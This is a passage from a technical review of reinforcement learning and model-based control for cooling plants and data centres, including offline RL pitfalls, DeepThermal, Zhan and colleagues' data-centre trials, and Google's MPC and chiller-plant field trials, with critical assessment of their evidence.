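*Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which concerns models of electricity demand, states the general rule that a system can't be identified if the feedback is a constant multiple of the reading and nothing outside disturbs the loop. More complicated feedback helps. A PID controller, for example, also responds to accumulated past errors, so its valve doesn't move exactly in step with the present temperature. According to *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025),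 knowledge of the equipment and outside changes to the inputs also help. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that a small, bounded test signal can make the data informative even if the setpoint never changes, but adding that signal means experimenting on the plant.

### How ordinary value learning goes wrong

An RL algorithm that learns from these records will still assign some value to the third pump. Many algorithms estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate toward the target

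$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where *r* is the recorded reward and *s*′ the recorded next state. The maximum, however, covers every action *a*′ that the controller could take next, including those that the old rules never took. For those actions the neural network has no outcomes to fit, so its estimates are extrapolations, some too high and some too low. The maximum favours the ones that are too high. Training then copies the excess into the value of the recorded action one step earlier, and on the next pass into the step before that.

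If the maximum adds an excess *b* on every pass, each pass turns an existing error *e* into γ(*e* + *b*), and the error settles at γ*b*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and *b* = 1, the final error is 99, so an action with a true value of 100 would be estimated at 199. The optimizer's curse then recurs, because the policy chooses whichever actions the network overrates most.

A controller on a live plant would correct the mistake by running the third pump and reading the electricity meter, but a controller that learns offline never gets that reading. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested the effect of this on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of one algorithm on the same data, but let only one copy choose the robot's actions. The other copy did much worse in every trial. They also trained the algorithm on a million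 steps from an expert controller, as many as a chiller plant would record in nine and a half years at one step every five minutes. The algorithm soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task.

A policy's own mistakes can also lead it into conditions that the records don't cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, gives the example of a policy that learns by copying perfect examples. If it errs in a fraction ε of the recorded states, it may make up to about *H*²ε mistakes over *H* steps, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states where it errs again. A policy that also trains on the states it reaches itself makes at most about *H*ε. With 288 steps in a day and an error rate of 0.1%, the limits are 83 mistakes and 0.3. The first is a worst case, and a policy should make fewer mistakes in a building whose temperature tends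 to return to normal.

### Staying close to the records

Offline RL algorithms limit this damage by discouraging unfamiliar actions. Most either keep the policy near the recorded behaviour or lower value estimates that are uncertain, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Fujimoto and colleagues took the first approach. Their algorithm learns which actions are typical of each state, generates several of them, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. They proved that a simple version performs at least as well as the recorded policy when it starts from a recorded state, if the system has a finite number of states and no randomness. Real plants have continuous temperatures and are exposed to unpredictable weather, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. Another popular algorithm, implicit Q-learning, never estimates the value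 of an unrecorded action. It learns which recorded actions turned out better than usual and trains the policy to favour those.

The second approach, often called pessimism, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In its simplest form the score of an action is

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where *u* measures how uncertain the estimate is and λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the model estimates that the third pump saves 4 kW, with an uncertainty of 10 kW. With λ = 1 the score is −6, so the controller keeps running two pumps. That is the right choice at plant B and the wrong one at plant A. The controller still has no idea which plant it is running, but it has picked the action with a known result, which is sensible where failure is costly.

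How much an offline algorithm can improve on the old control depends on how much that control varied. Operators on different shifts make different choices, and people override the rules or change setpoints. The algorithm can combine good decisions from different days, even if no single day contained them all. But if the old rules always produced the same action in the same conditions, a strict algorithm will reproduce them.

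Many simulated studies start from more varied data than a plant owner would have. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, generated records for a simulated chemical reactor by giving its conventional controllers random tunings. Policies trained on these records still had trouble holding the reactor exactly at its targets, so the researchers added a second network that adjusted each action before use. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) used training data that other RL controllers had produced in simulated buildings. One offline algorithm performed about as well as those controllers, which had learned by trial and error in the simulator.

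### Judging a new policy from old records

Before installing a policy, an owner will want an estimate of how well it will perform. Estimating this from another policy's records goes by the name of off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. For a sequence of decisions, the weight is

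$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} ,$$

where each π is the probability that a policy takes the recorded action in the recorded state.

Suppose the old controller ran a third pump in a random 10% of five-minute steps and the new policy always runs it. The method then counts each three-pump step ten times. To estimate the result of a full hour, it needs twelve such steps in a row. By chance, only one hour in a trillion would have them, and the method would count that hour a trillion times. Refinements reduce the problem, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that the estimates often remain too erratic to use.

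The calculation is impossible for a deterministic controller, which always takes the same action in the same state. Its probability of running the third pump at 500 tons is zero, so the records contain nothing to reweight. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats this as harder than the ordinary case, in which the old policy omitted some actions but chose randomly among the rest. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives an example from recommendation systems. A list of three items has six possible orders, so a system that always shows the same order yields no data on the other five.

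Random actions would fix this. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), choosing uniformly among all actions gives the smallest worst-case error when nobody knows which policy they will later evaluate, but it also means taking undesirable actions. On a chiller plant, those would include setpoints that leave the building too warm.

Engineers often fit a model of the plant to its records and test the policy in that model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replays a year of records in ten-minute steps and estimates how much energy slightly different coolant temperatures and flows would have saved. The estimate is more believable because the changes are small and stay within ranges the plant has already used, but it is still the only evidence of a saving.

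A model's accuracy on fresh records from the same controller is poor evidence that it will predict the effects of new actions well. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) reports that a model with built-in physics learned from five days of data-centre records and predicted the next two with average errors within 5%, while a model without built-in physics had errors of 7–9%. Both tests used ordinary operating data. The three valve models above would make identical predictions on such data, even though they differ on whether opening the valve cools the room. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it actually saves.

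### Coal-fired power stations

Chinese coal-fired power stations were an early field application of offline RL. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends settings for burning coal more efficiently. Mills grind the coal to powder, blowers inject the powder and air into the burner at 20 to 48 points, and the heat makes steam for a turbine. Operators run this process partly by hand. The researchers wanted to adjust about 100 valves, baffles and other controls, and they judged an accurate physical simulator impossible to build.

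They used one to two years of records from each station, which gave one to two million samples at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. They left out older data because the equipment had changed. They trained a neural network on the records to predict combustion, with separate parts for grinding, burning and steam. They then trained the RL algorithm in this learned simulator, subject to two checks.

The first check adds small random changes to the inputs of a simulated step. If the prediction changes a lot, the algorithm discards the step as unreliable. The second estimates how common that combination of state and action is in the real records. Let *p* be this estimate and *l* a threshold. When *p* is below *l*, the algorithm reduces the reward:

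$$\hat r \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)},$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm trains on the remaining simulated steps together with the real ones. It also learns a separate value function for breaches of limits on load, pressure and temperature.

DeepThermal displayed its recommended settings next to the current ones, and operators adjusted the boilers themselves. In published tests at two stations, each lasting about one to two hours, the largest rise in combustion efficiency per test ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. In one test, on 18 July 2020, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99% in about an hour, while nitrogen oxides in the flue gas fell by 8%. The paper estimates that a gain of half a percentage point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

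But the evidence is weak. Each test compared the boiler with its own state at the start, with no parallel period under the old practice, so a change in the coal or the weather could account for some of the gain. The published figures are also the largest increases during each test, which tend to overstate the average. Operators took part in the tests, so it is hard to know how the policy would have done by itself.

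### A production data centre

In a later project, Zhan's group let a policy trained offline operate the equipment. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, which housed the servers of a large video-sharing website. In each room, 10 or 11 air-cooling units blow air over chilled-water coils and into the cold aisles, where the servers draw it in. A PID controller on each unit normally sets the fan speed and how far the water valve opens. The policy set both directly every five minutes, so it worked at a lower level than the supervisory controllers described earlier.

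The training data consisted of about 180,000 samples from 20 months of ordinary operation in Room A and 140,000 from 15 months in Room B. PID controllers ran the units throughout, and staff seldom changed the temperature setpoints, so fan speeds and valve openings stayed within narrow ranges. The little variation came mostly from the PID loops responding to changing conditions.

Zhan and colleagues made up for some of the missing variety with knowledge of the room. Their graph neural network represents each sensor and cooling unit as a point and connects the points that should affect one another, linking each sensor to nearby sensors and to the units that cool it. The model doesn't have to learn from the data that a unit has little effect on the far side of the room. When they removed this structure, prediction errors rose, especially for predictions several steps ahead.

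The second addition was time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics also hold when time runs backward. The model converts the readings and actions into a compact internal description *z*. One network, *f*, predicts how the state part of this description will change over the next step. Another, *g*, starts from the resulting state and predicts the change that would undo the step. The two predictions should cancel, and training penalises any remainder:

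$$\ell_T = \big\| f(z_s, z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s,z_a),\, z_a\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Heat does not flow backward from a cold aisle to a hot one, but the formula doesn't require that. It requires only that the two networks agree about the same step. They tend to disagree about unfamiliar actions, so a large remainder is a useful warning. The policy maximises

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) \;-\; \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 \;-\; \ell_T ,$$

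in which the first term rewards a high estimated value, the second keeps the policy near the recorded action *a*, and the third steers it away from actions on which the networks disagree.

The reward also made the problem easier. Its energy terms were a formula, the cube of each fan's speed plus a penalty for opening the valve, so the algorithm had to learn from the records only how temperatures would respond, not how much electricity a slower fan saves. Because power rises with the cube of speed, slowing all the fans equally by 5–8% would cut their power by 14–21%. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves slightly more.

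The data centre's operator let the policy control only four units per room at first, then six, and finally all, while PID controllers ran the rest. The researchers checked candidate policies against the records and inspected their recommendations before letting them act. In operation, the software removed faulty sensor data and averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. The 25 °C limit in the cold aisles was only a penalty in the reward, so the learned policy did not strictly enforce it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may not be enough in unusual conditions.

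Their main measure is the electricity used by a room's air-cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by its servers.

| Period in 2024 | Units under the policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May, 6.5 and 7.5 hours | None (PID control) | 4.42%, 4.32% | 6.03%, 6.04% |
| 7–9 May, 6.5 to 7.5 hours a day | Four or six | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 23–29 September | All | 3.63% | 5.06% |
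| 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | All | 3.40% | 4.85% |

These reductions of 14–21% apply only to the air-cooling units, which use much less electricity than the servers, so the saving equals about 0.6–1.2% of the servers' consumption. Opening the valves could shift work to the chillers. In two before-and-after checks, the chilled-water temperature and the frequency of the water pumps stayed about the same, which suggests no large shift, although neither directly measures the chillers' electricity use.

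The largest savings, 20% and 21%, are the least certain, because they come from comparing one to two days in autumn with a few hours in May. The strongest evidence is a longer comparison in Room B, where the policy ran four units for two weeks from 17 June and the PID controllers ran the same units for the next two weeks. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load, and the saving grew as the load rose. The cold aisles stayed below 25 °C under both controllers. Alternating the controllers every day or two would have guarded better against changes between the two fortnights.

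The policy ran for a total of more than 2,000 hours in 2024, and the researchers reported no breach of a safety or operating limit. That may be too little time to reveal rare failures.

The production rooms were too risky for testing rival methods, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They deliberately collected more varied training data there, over 61 days. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two other RL methods, including a well-known pessimistic one, saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. The new method stayed within the limit and had the best energy efficiency at every load. It saved less energy without the time-reversal term. The test used real equipment, but the six-hour runs were short.

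The results come from one commercial site and from people with a commercial interest in them. Global Data Solutions, a data-centre company, helped fund the work and employed four of the researchers, and Zhan and colleagues use the project's website to advertise jobs at their own industrial AI start-up. Still, the policy controlled working equipment in a closed loop and was trained without a simulator or any exploration. The results show that narrow records can be enough for a modest improvement when the designers know the energy formula and the layout of the room. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) supports the general approach with a mathematical argument that built-in physics reduces the error of a model learned from records of rule-based control.

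### Borrowing experience from other plants

Records from other sites could also supply missing information. A hundred similar chiller plants would probably include some that had run a third pump at 500 tons. A model pretrained on all their records could estimate whether plant A or plant B is more typical, and then adapt to a new site with little local data. A large language model might contribute engineering knowledge from its training text, such as the relation between fan speed and power. Both approaches assume that the new plant resembles the others, which may not be true if it has a worn pump or a mislabelled valve.

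Work of this kind has begun on data centres. *DCoPilot* (2026) uses generative AI to adapt control policies as a data centre's conditions change. *LC-Opt* (2025) is a benchmark for RL and for AI agents, which are often built on language models. It simulates the liquid cooling at Frontier, an American supercomputer, and its developers checked the simulation against Frontier's operating data. These tests are simulated, but the developers plan to move next to a small physical cooling rig and then to a real data centre, where the controller would at first calculate actions without applying them, as the MPC controller at Berkeley did.

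## How have controllers learned by acting on working cooling plants?

Records made under fixed rules contain little information about settings those rules never used, so someone eventually has to try new settings on the plant. Google's engineers did this in stages. They began with software that only gave advice, then let one controller experiment on a server floor for a few hours, and then gave another direct control of cooling plants at several data centres. In 2021 they applied a similar method to two chiller plants outside the company, where they had no accurate simulator.

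### Advice to the operators

The work began as a side project in which Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team, used neural networks to study the sites' energy use (Kava, 2014, *Better data centers through machine learning*). The usual measure of a data centre's energy efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole building's energy use divided by that of its computers. A PUE of 1.12 means that for every 100 kWh the computers use, cooling and other overheads use another 12.

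Two years later, Gao was working with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to turn predictions into recommendations. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe training a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict average future PUE. They used two more groups to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour and check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

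In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalled that operators checked their email about every 15 minutes for new instructions and entered them by hand. At a site in Iowa, Gao and the operators thought the advice was wrong, but they tried it and energy use fell.

Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, which reduced the PUE overhead by 15%. At a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the overhead from 12 kWh to 10.2 kWh for every 100 kWh the computing equipment uses, and cut the building's total electricity use by 1.6%. Their published evidence is a graph of one "typical day", on which PUE dropped when the operators began following the recommendations and rose again when they stopped. This is good evidence that the advice had an effect at that plant, but a single day can't show how large the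 effect would be over a year. Gao said in the interview that the pilot covered only "a couple of data centers". Evans and Gao promised a publication with the details, but two years later the trade magazine Electronics Cooling (2018) said that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

Another Google team worked on controlling air cooling inside the server rooms. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for the fans and water valves of several dozen air-handling units, much like the cooling units in Zhan and colleagues' server rooms. Each unit already had its own PID controller. Because these controllers worked independently, some units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full capacity, and another layer of software had to rebalance them.

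The new controller was a form of MPC that learned its model on site. The model was linear, meaning that it predicted each reading as a weighted sum of recent readings and settings:

$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{5}A_k\,x_{t-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}B_k\,u_{t-k}+C\,d_{t-1}.$$

*x* stands for the temperatures and air pressures, *u* for the fan speeds and valve openings, and *d* for conditions the controller can't influence, namely the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. Learning the model means finding the weights *A*, *B* and *C*. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses data from the last two and a half minutes. To reduce the number of weights, Lazic and colleagues made the prediction for each sensor depend only on nearby equipment. They also used the same weights for parts of the floor with the same layout, so that data from one row improved predictions for the others.

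The controller started with a model that predicted no change at all. For three hours, or 360 steps, it moved every fan and valve at random within limits:

$$u_{t+1}=\max\!\big(u_{\min},\,\min(u_{\max},\,u_t+v_t)\big),\qquad v_t\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta).$$

The random change *v* could never exceed Δ, because large jumps wear out the hardware. If Δ is two percentage points and a fan's upper limit is 80%, a fan at 79% that draws an increase of 1.7 points rises only to 80%. The engineers took the safe ranges from records of past operation. Where none exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

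These limits apply to the fans and valves, and the formula does not check the temperature of the cold aisles. Safety therefore depended on choosing ranges in which no likely combination of settings would overheat the servers. In the peer reviews that NIPS published for *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points.

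After the three hours, the controller used its model every 30 seconds to plan how to hold the temperatures and pressures at their targets while using little fan power and water. It kept updating the model, but only with readings that differed from the prediction by more than two standard deviations of the usual error. Otherwise, data from many hours of steady operation would have outweighed the three hours of varied data.

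To test whether the random exploration was worthwhile, the team trained the same kind of model on two other datasets. One was a week of records from the PID controllers, and the other was from three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best under its current model. Each model then ran the floor for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in arbitrary units, when temperatures and pressures were close to their targets.

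| Incoming water | Server load | Random exploration, 3 hours | PID records, 1 week | No deliberate exploration, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C or cooler | 70% of maximum or less | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Warmer | 70% or less | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| 20.5 °C or cooler | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Warmer | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |

Cooling with the model trained on random exploration cost 3–11% less than with the model trained on PID records, which had 56 times as much data. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model could fit the records well without learning what the fans and valves do. The difference from the third model was larger, at 15–24%. A controller that always takes the action that looks best can settle on a wrong model, because it never tries the settings that would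 expose the error.

Each model was tested for only one day. When times far from the targets are included, the first two models had almost the same cost, 115.9 and 116.6, although the one trained on PID records missed its targets more often. The incoming water was also warmer on the third model's day, as a reviewer pointed out, and the four rows correct for that only roughly.

Lazic and colleagues also compared a day under the new controller with a week under the old PID controllers. With the same temperature targets, cooling cost 6% less under the new controller. When it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly, which the PID controllers could not do, cooling cost about 9% less. The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load light. The team said a precise figure would require longer experiments. They also noted that engineers normally need weeks to set up and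 test the controls on a new floor.

### Direct control of Google's cooling plants

By then DeepMind's advisory system was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Its operators had asked for savings without the manual work. At first the team did not know whether software in the cloud could run such large machines. Gao remembered standing in a 90-megawatt data centre beside a chiller the size of a bus, which started up after a colleague submitted a code change from a laptop.

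Every five minutes the software read the sensors, predicted the effects of many possible actions on energy use, and chose the action with the lowest predicted use among those that met the safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a second set of limits. If the controller broke a limit anyway, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the conventional rules at any time.

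Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao measured efficiency as electricity used per unit of cooling and compared it with the plants' performance before the controller took over. They kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

They attributed the growing improvement to more data, and the number of training examples did rise from about 12 million to over 80 million, but the season also changed. The graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018 and shows an average over the previous twelve months. When a controller is new, this average includes only a few months of its operation, so the mix of seasons changes from point to point. One operator praised the system for using winter weather to make unusually cold water, so some of the improvement may have come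 from the winter. Comparing the controller with past performance also mixes its effect with that of any other change at the sites. Alternating between the controller and the old rules would have separated these causes.

The controller continued to surprise people. During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, it changed a plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). After looking more closely, they concluded that the new settings saved energy in those conditions.

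Whether this work counts as reinforcement learning is debatable. Neither of DeepMind's two posts uses the term, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive. Luo and colleagues, who include people from Google and DeepMind, call their method reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the data-centre controller. This is first-hand support for calling the 2018 system reinforcement learning, but not the 2016 advisory system.

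### Two chiller plants without a simulator

Luo and colleagues published the algorithm, the limits and many of the difficulties, which the data-centre posts had left out. Their controller ran two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other serving a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both were harder to control than Google's data centres because demand changed with the number of people inside and the controller had to coordinate several chillers.

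Each day the software retrained ten neural networks. They had the same structure but started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. Each network used 50 sensor readings and 12 proposed settings to make 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that particular sensors would reach in that time. Where the ten networks disagreed, the software treated the prediction as uncertain.

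The networks learned from measured results alone, which avoided the errors that build up in ordinary value learning. Their time horizon was only 15 minutes, so they could not learn about slower effects.

Every five minutes, the controller went through these steps:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the fixed limits on actions. Most were close to the current settings, and a few were further away.
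2. For each combination, the ten networks predicted the energy use and the 24 sensor values. The controller used the average of the ten predictions, μ, and their standard deviation, σ.
3. It removed every combination for which μ + σ exceeded the limit *u* on a sensor. If the limit on the supply water was 45 °F and the prediction was 44.5 °F with a standard deviation of 0.7, the combination was out, even though the average prediction was acceptable.
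4. In 95% of cases, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest value of μ + σ for energy. In the other 5%, it explored by drawing one at random, with higher probabilities for combinations that had a low value of μ − σ.

Suppose the networks predict 300 kW for a familiar combination, with a standard deviation of 5, and 310 kW for an unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 30. The cautious scores are 305 and 340, so the controller normally picks the familiar combination. The optimistic scores are 295 and 280, so when it explores, it favours the unfamiliar one, which might be much better.

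The caution was necessary because of the optimizer's curse. If the errors in 100,000 predictions were independent, the lowest prediction would be more than four standard deviations too low on average, so adding back one standard deviation would not be enough. Predictions for similar settings tend to have similar errors, so the actual underestimate was smaller.

A 5% exploration rate is low, at about 14 exploratory decisions in a full day of 288. The controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months, so it made at most about 650 such decisions at each site. Each exploratory setting also lasted for only five of the 15 minutes over which the software measured its effect. Yet Luo and colleagues found that the data from the new controller covered a wide range of actions. Much of that variety must have come from the other 95% of decisions, in which the controller responded to changing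 conditions with settings that the old rules would not have used.

### A model that ignored the controls

The first models predicted energy use accurately but were useless for control. They were neural networks trained on records of the plant running under the old rules, and they learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings. The controller had to compare 100,000 combinations of settings, and it couldn't choose between them because the models predicted the same result for each one.

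The usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal the fault, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests of cause and effect. One test took a recorded moment when the chillers' setpoint was 42 °F (about 6 °C), raised and lowered that setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit in the model, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. Another took a moment with two chillers running and used the model to predict the effect of switching one off. The expected answers, for a few dozen such relationships, came from cooling engineers and careful analysis of the records. The team used the average error across these relationships as the main criterion for deciding whether to install a new model.

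These tests rely on the engineers' expectations, so they can catch a model that contradicts established knowledge but can't confirm a relationship that nobody knew about. Some of the expected values also came from the old records, in which the number of running chillers depended on the load. To reduce the effect of this dependence, the engineers compared only moments with similar conditions.

To pass the tests, the team cut the inputs from 176 available sensors to 50 and used different subsets for different predictions. With fewer other readings, the networks had to use the settings. The team accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

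The model still could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected the plant's energy use, although the pumps use a lot of power. Luo and colleagues solved this by discarding the old controller's records and training only on data from the new one, even though there were about ten times as many old records. They suspect that the old rules had tied the number of pumps so closely to other conditions that the networks could not separate its effect. A small amount of data from varied actions was more useful on these plants than a large amount from fixed rules, as it had been on the server floor.

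### Eighty-three constraints

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits were complicated. For example, the maximum allowed value of one water temperature depended on six other readings and settings.

The constraints together sometimes ruled out every combination the controller considered. The team then had to work out which limits were in conflict with Trane, the company whose building management system ran the plants. They found other mistakes by comparing the new controller's decisions with those of the old rule-based one. Several times the old controller had taken an action that the new one would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, so the team relaxed those constraints. Some limits on sensor readings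 were so tight that both controllers broke them.

The new controller was guaranteed to obey only the 59 limits on actions. The facility managers tolerated small breaches of the 24 limits on sensor readings, and during the experiment the new controller stayed within those limits about as often as the old one did.

Luo and colleagues wrote rules for how many chillers to run, based on engineering knowledge and past data. They did not leave this decision to the networks because the two-hour rule on switching meant that stopping a chiller required predicting whether the others could cope for two hours, far beyond the networks' 15-minute horizon. The existing system still set the order in which the chillers start, because that order changes only every few weeks. The networks chose the remaining settings, whose effects appear quickly.

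The old rules ran each plant by default, and a Trane operator had to turn a switch before the plant would accept commands from the new controller. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the new controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either Trane or the Google team could also stop it by hand if they disliked its recommendations. After any such stop, someone at Trane had to turn the switch again.

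Several of these interruptions led the team to discover faulty data. Sensor readings had stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or used different units from the constraints. The engineers turned the faults from the first site into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker to prepare.

### Savings of 9% and 13%

The trial was better designed than the data-centre work. The two controllers alternated daily, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the plant could still be responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor conditions and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant had spent in it.

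The learning controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Some of the saving came from a better balance between the cooling towers and the chillers. The controller adjusted the condenser-water setpoint to the conditions and on average set it lower than the constant value the old rules used.

The trials ran as the weather changed between warm and cool, so these are not annual figures. The controller saved most when the air was cool and the load was light. On hot days with a heavy load, the machines were already running near capacity, so there was less to optimise. Suppose a controller saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. It would save 11% overall if 60% of the hours were mild, but 8% if only 30% were. A plant in a hot climate would probably save less than these two did.

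The measured saving also depends on the baseline. The team had improved the old rules before the trial, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant, but a better rule might have captured part of the saving without any learning. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control* (2026) tested this in simulations of an office building in Brisbane. When RL controlled both the choice of chillers and the condenser-water setpoint, it beat a well-chosen rule by only 1.3%. Its advantage was considerably larger when the plant could store chilled water and electricity prices varied through the day. The simulated plants were small and had none of the sensor faults of real ones, so the results don't carry over directly, but they suggest that owners should try a better condenser-water rule before they pay for a learning controller.

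The savings at one site grew as the trial went on. The controller may have improved as it collected data, but the engineers were also fixing its software, and cooler autumn weather left more room for savings. We can't tell from the trial how much each of these contributed. Luo and colleagues didn't test the controller with individual parts removed, because each test would have needed weeks of operation in comparable weather, so nobody knows how much the 5% exploration helped. The 9% and 13% savings came from a learning controller together with engineers who watched it closely and kept repairing it.

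### A sensor two degrees out

One efficiency gain the controller discovered depended on a single sensor. Each chiller held its setpoint using a sensor that measured the temperature of the water leaving it. A master sensor on the main supply pipe determined whether the plant was meeting its limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C). The two should have agreed closely, but a chiller's sensor sometimes read 2 °F higher than the master sensor. A chiller set to 45 °F then delivered water that measured 43 °F in the main pipe, and cooling the water more than necessary used extra electricity.

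The controller learned from the data that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get 45 °F at the master sensor, although it had no prior information about the faulty calibration. The old rules could not make this correction.

Luo and colleagues assumed the master sensor was right. But a difference between two sensors' readings doesn't show which one is wrong, and the controller would have learned the same correction whichever sensor was wrong.

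| Correct sensor | Chiller setpoint | Actual supply temperature | Master sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 45 °F | 43 °F | 43 °F |
| Master | 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| Chiller's own | 45 °F | 45 °F | 43 °F |
| Chiller's own | 47 °F | 47 °F, above the limit | 45 °F |

In the last row, the water is too warm and no alarm goes off, because the constraint, the training data and the fallback all use the master sensor. An uncorrected setpoint of 45 °F would have been safe whichever sensor was right. Water two degrees warmer would at worst make a building more humid, but relying on one sensor in this way could be dangerous in a plant where the limit protects equipment or people. A third sensor, or regular checks with a reference thermometer, would show which sensor is right.

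Repairing a sensor can also cause trouble. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F would suddenly produce water at 47 °F. The master sensor would register the breach, but the networks would have weeks of data with the old difference between the two sensors and only a few hours with the new one.

### Google's cooling work in 2025 and 2026

Google does not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether its data-centre controller is still running, at how many sites, or with what savings. People still cite the savings figure from 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) called that figure the industry's best-known benchmark, and warned that published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators assessing their own sites.

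Later coverage has also exaggerated the result. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported that DeepMind's networks had cut cooling energy by 40% across Google's worldwide fleet and improved overall PUE by 15%. Gao reported the 40% only for a pilot at a couple of data centres. The 15% was a cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, not in PUE itself. Cutting a PUE of 1.12 by 15% would bring it to 0.95, which is impossible because the whole building would then use less energy than the computers inside it.

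Gao has since left Google and co-founded Phaidra, which sells learning controllers for data centres and other industrial sites. Another co-founder, Veda Panneershelvam, had worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Phaidra's company history, *Built on operational expertise*, presents the 40% result as proof that AI can safely optimise such plants, a claim in which the company has a commercial interest.

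The two trials with Trane did not lead to a documented wider rollout either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats them as field experiments, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms. One reason is the engineering work needed at each site. Luo and colleagues found no ready-made RL algorithm that worked on their plants, and they wrote that controllers would have to be installed at new sites with much less of this work to have a large effect on energy use.

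They also proposed building simulators of many different plants, first to check changes to their models and perhaps later to train controllers before installation. Some of the team had already started on one. *LC-Opt*, the supercomputer benchmark paper, goes further and calls it infeasible to develop and compare controllers on a live machine that costs millions of dollars. Its plan lets a controller act on a production data centre only in the last phase, under supervision and on a non-critical part of the cooling.

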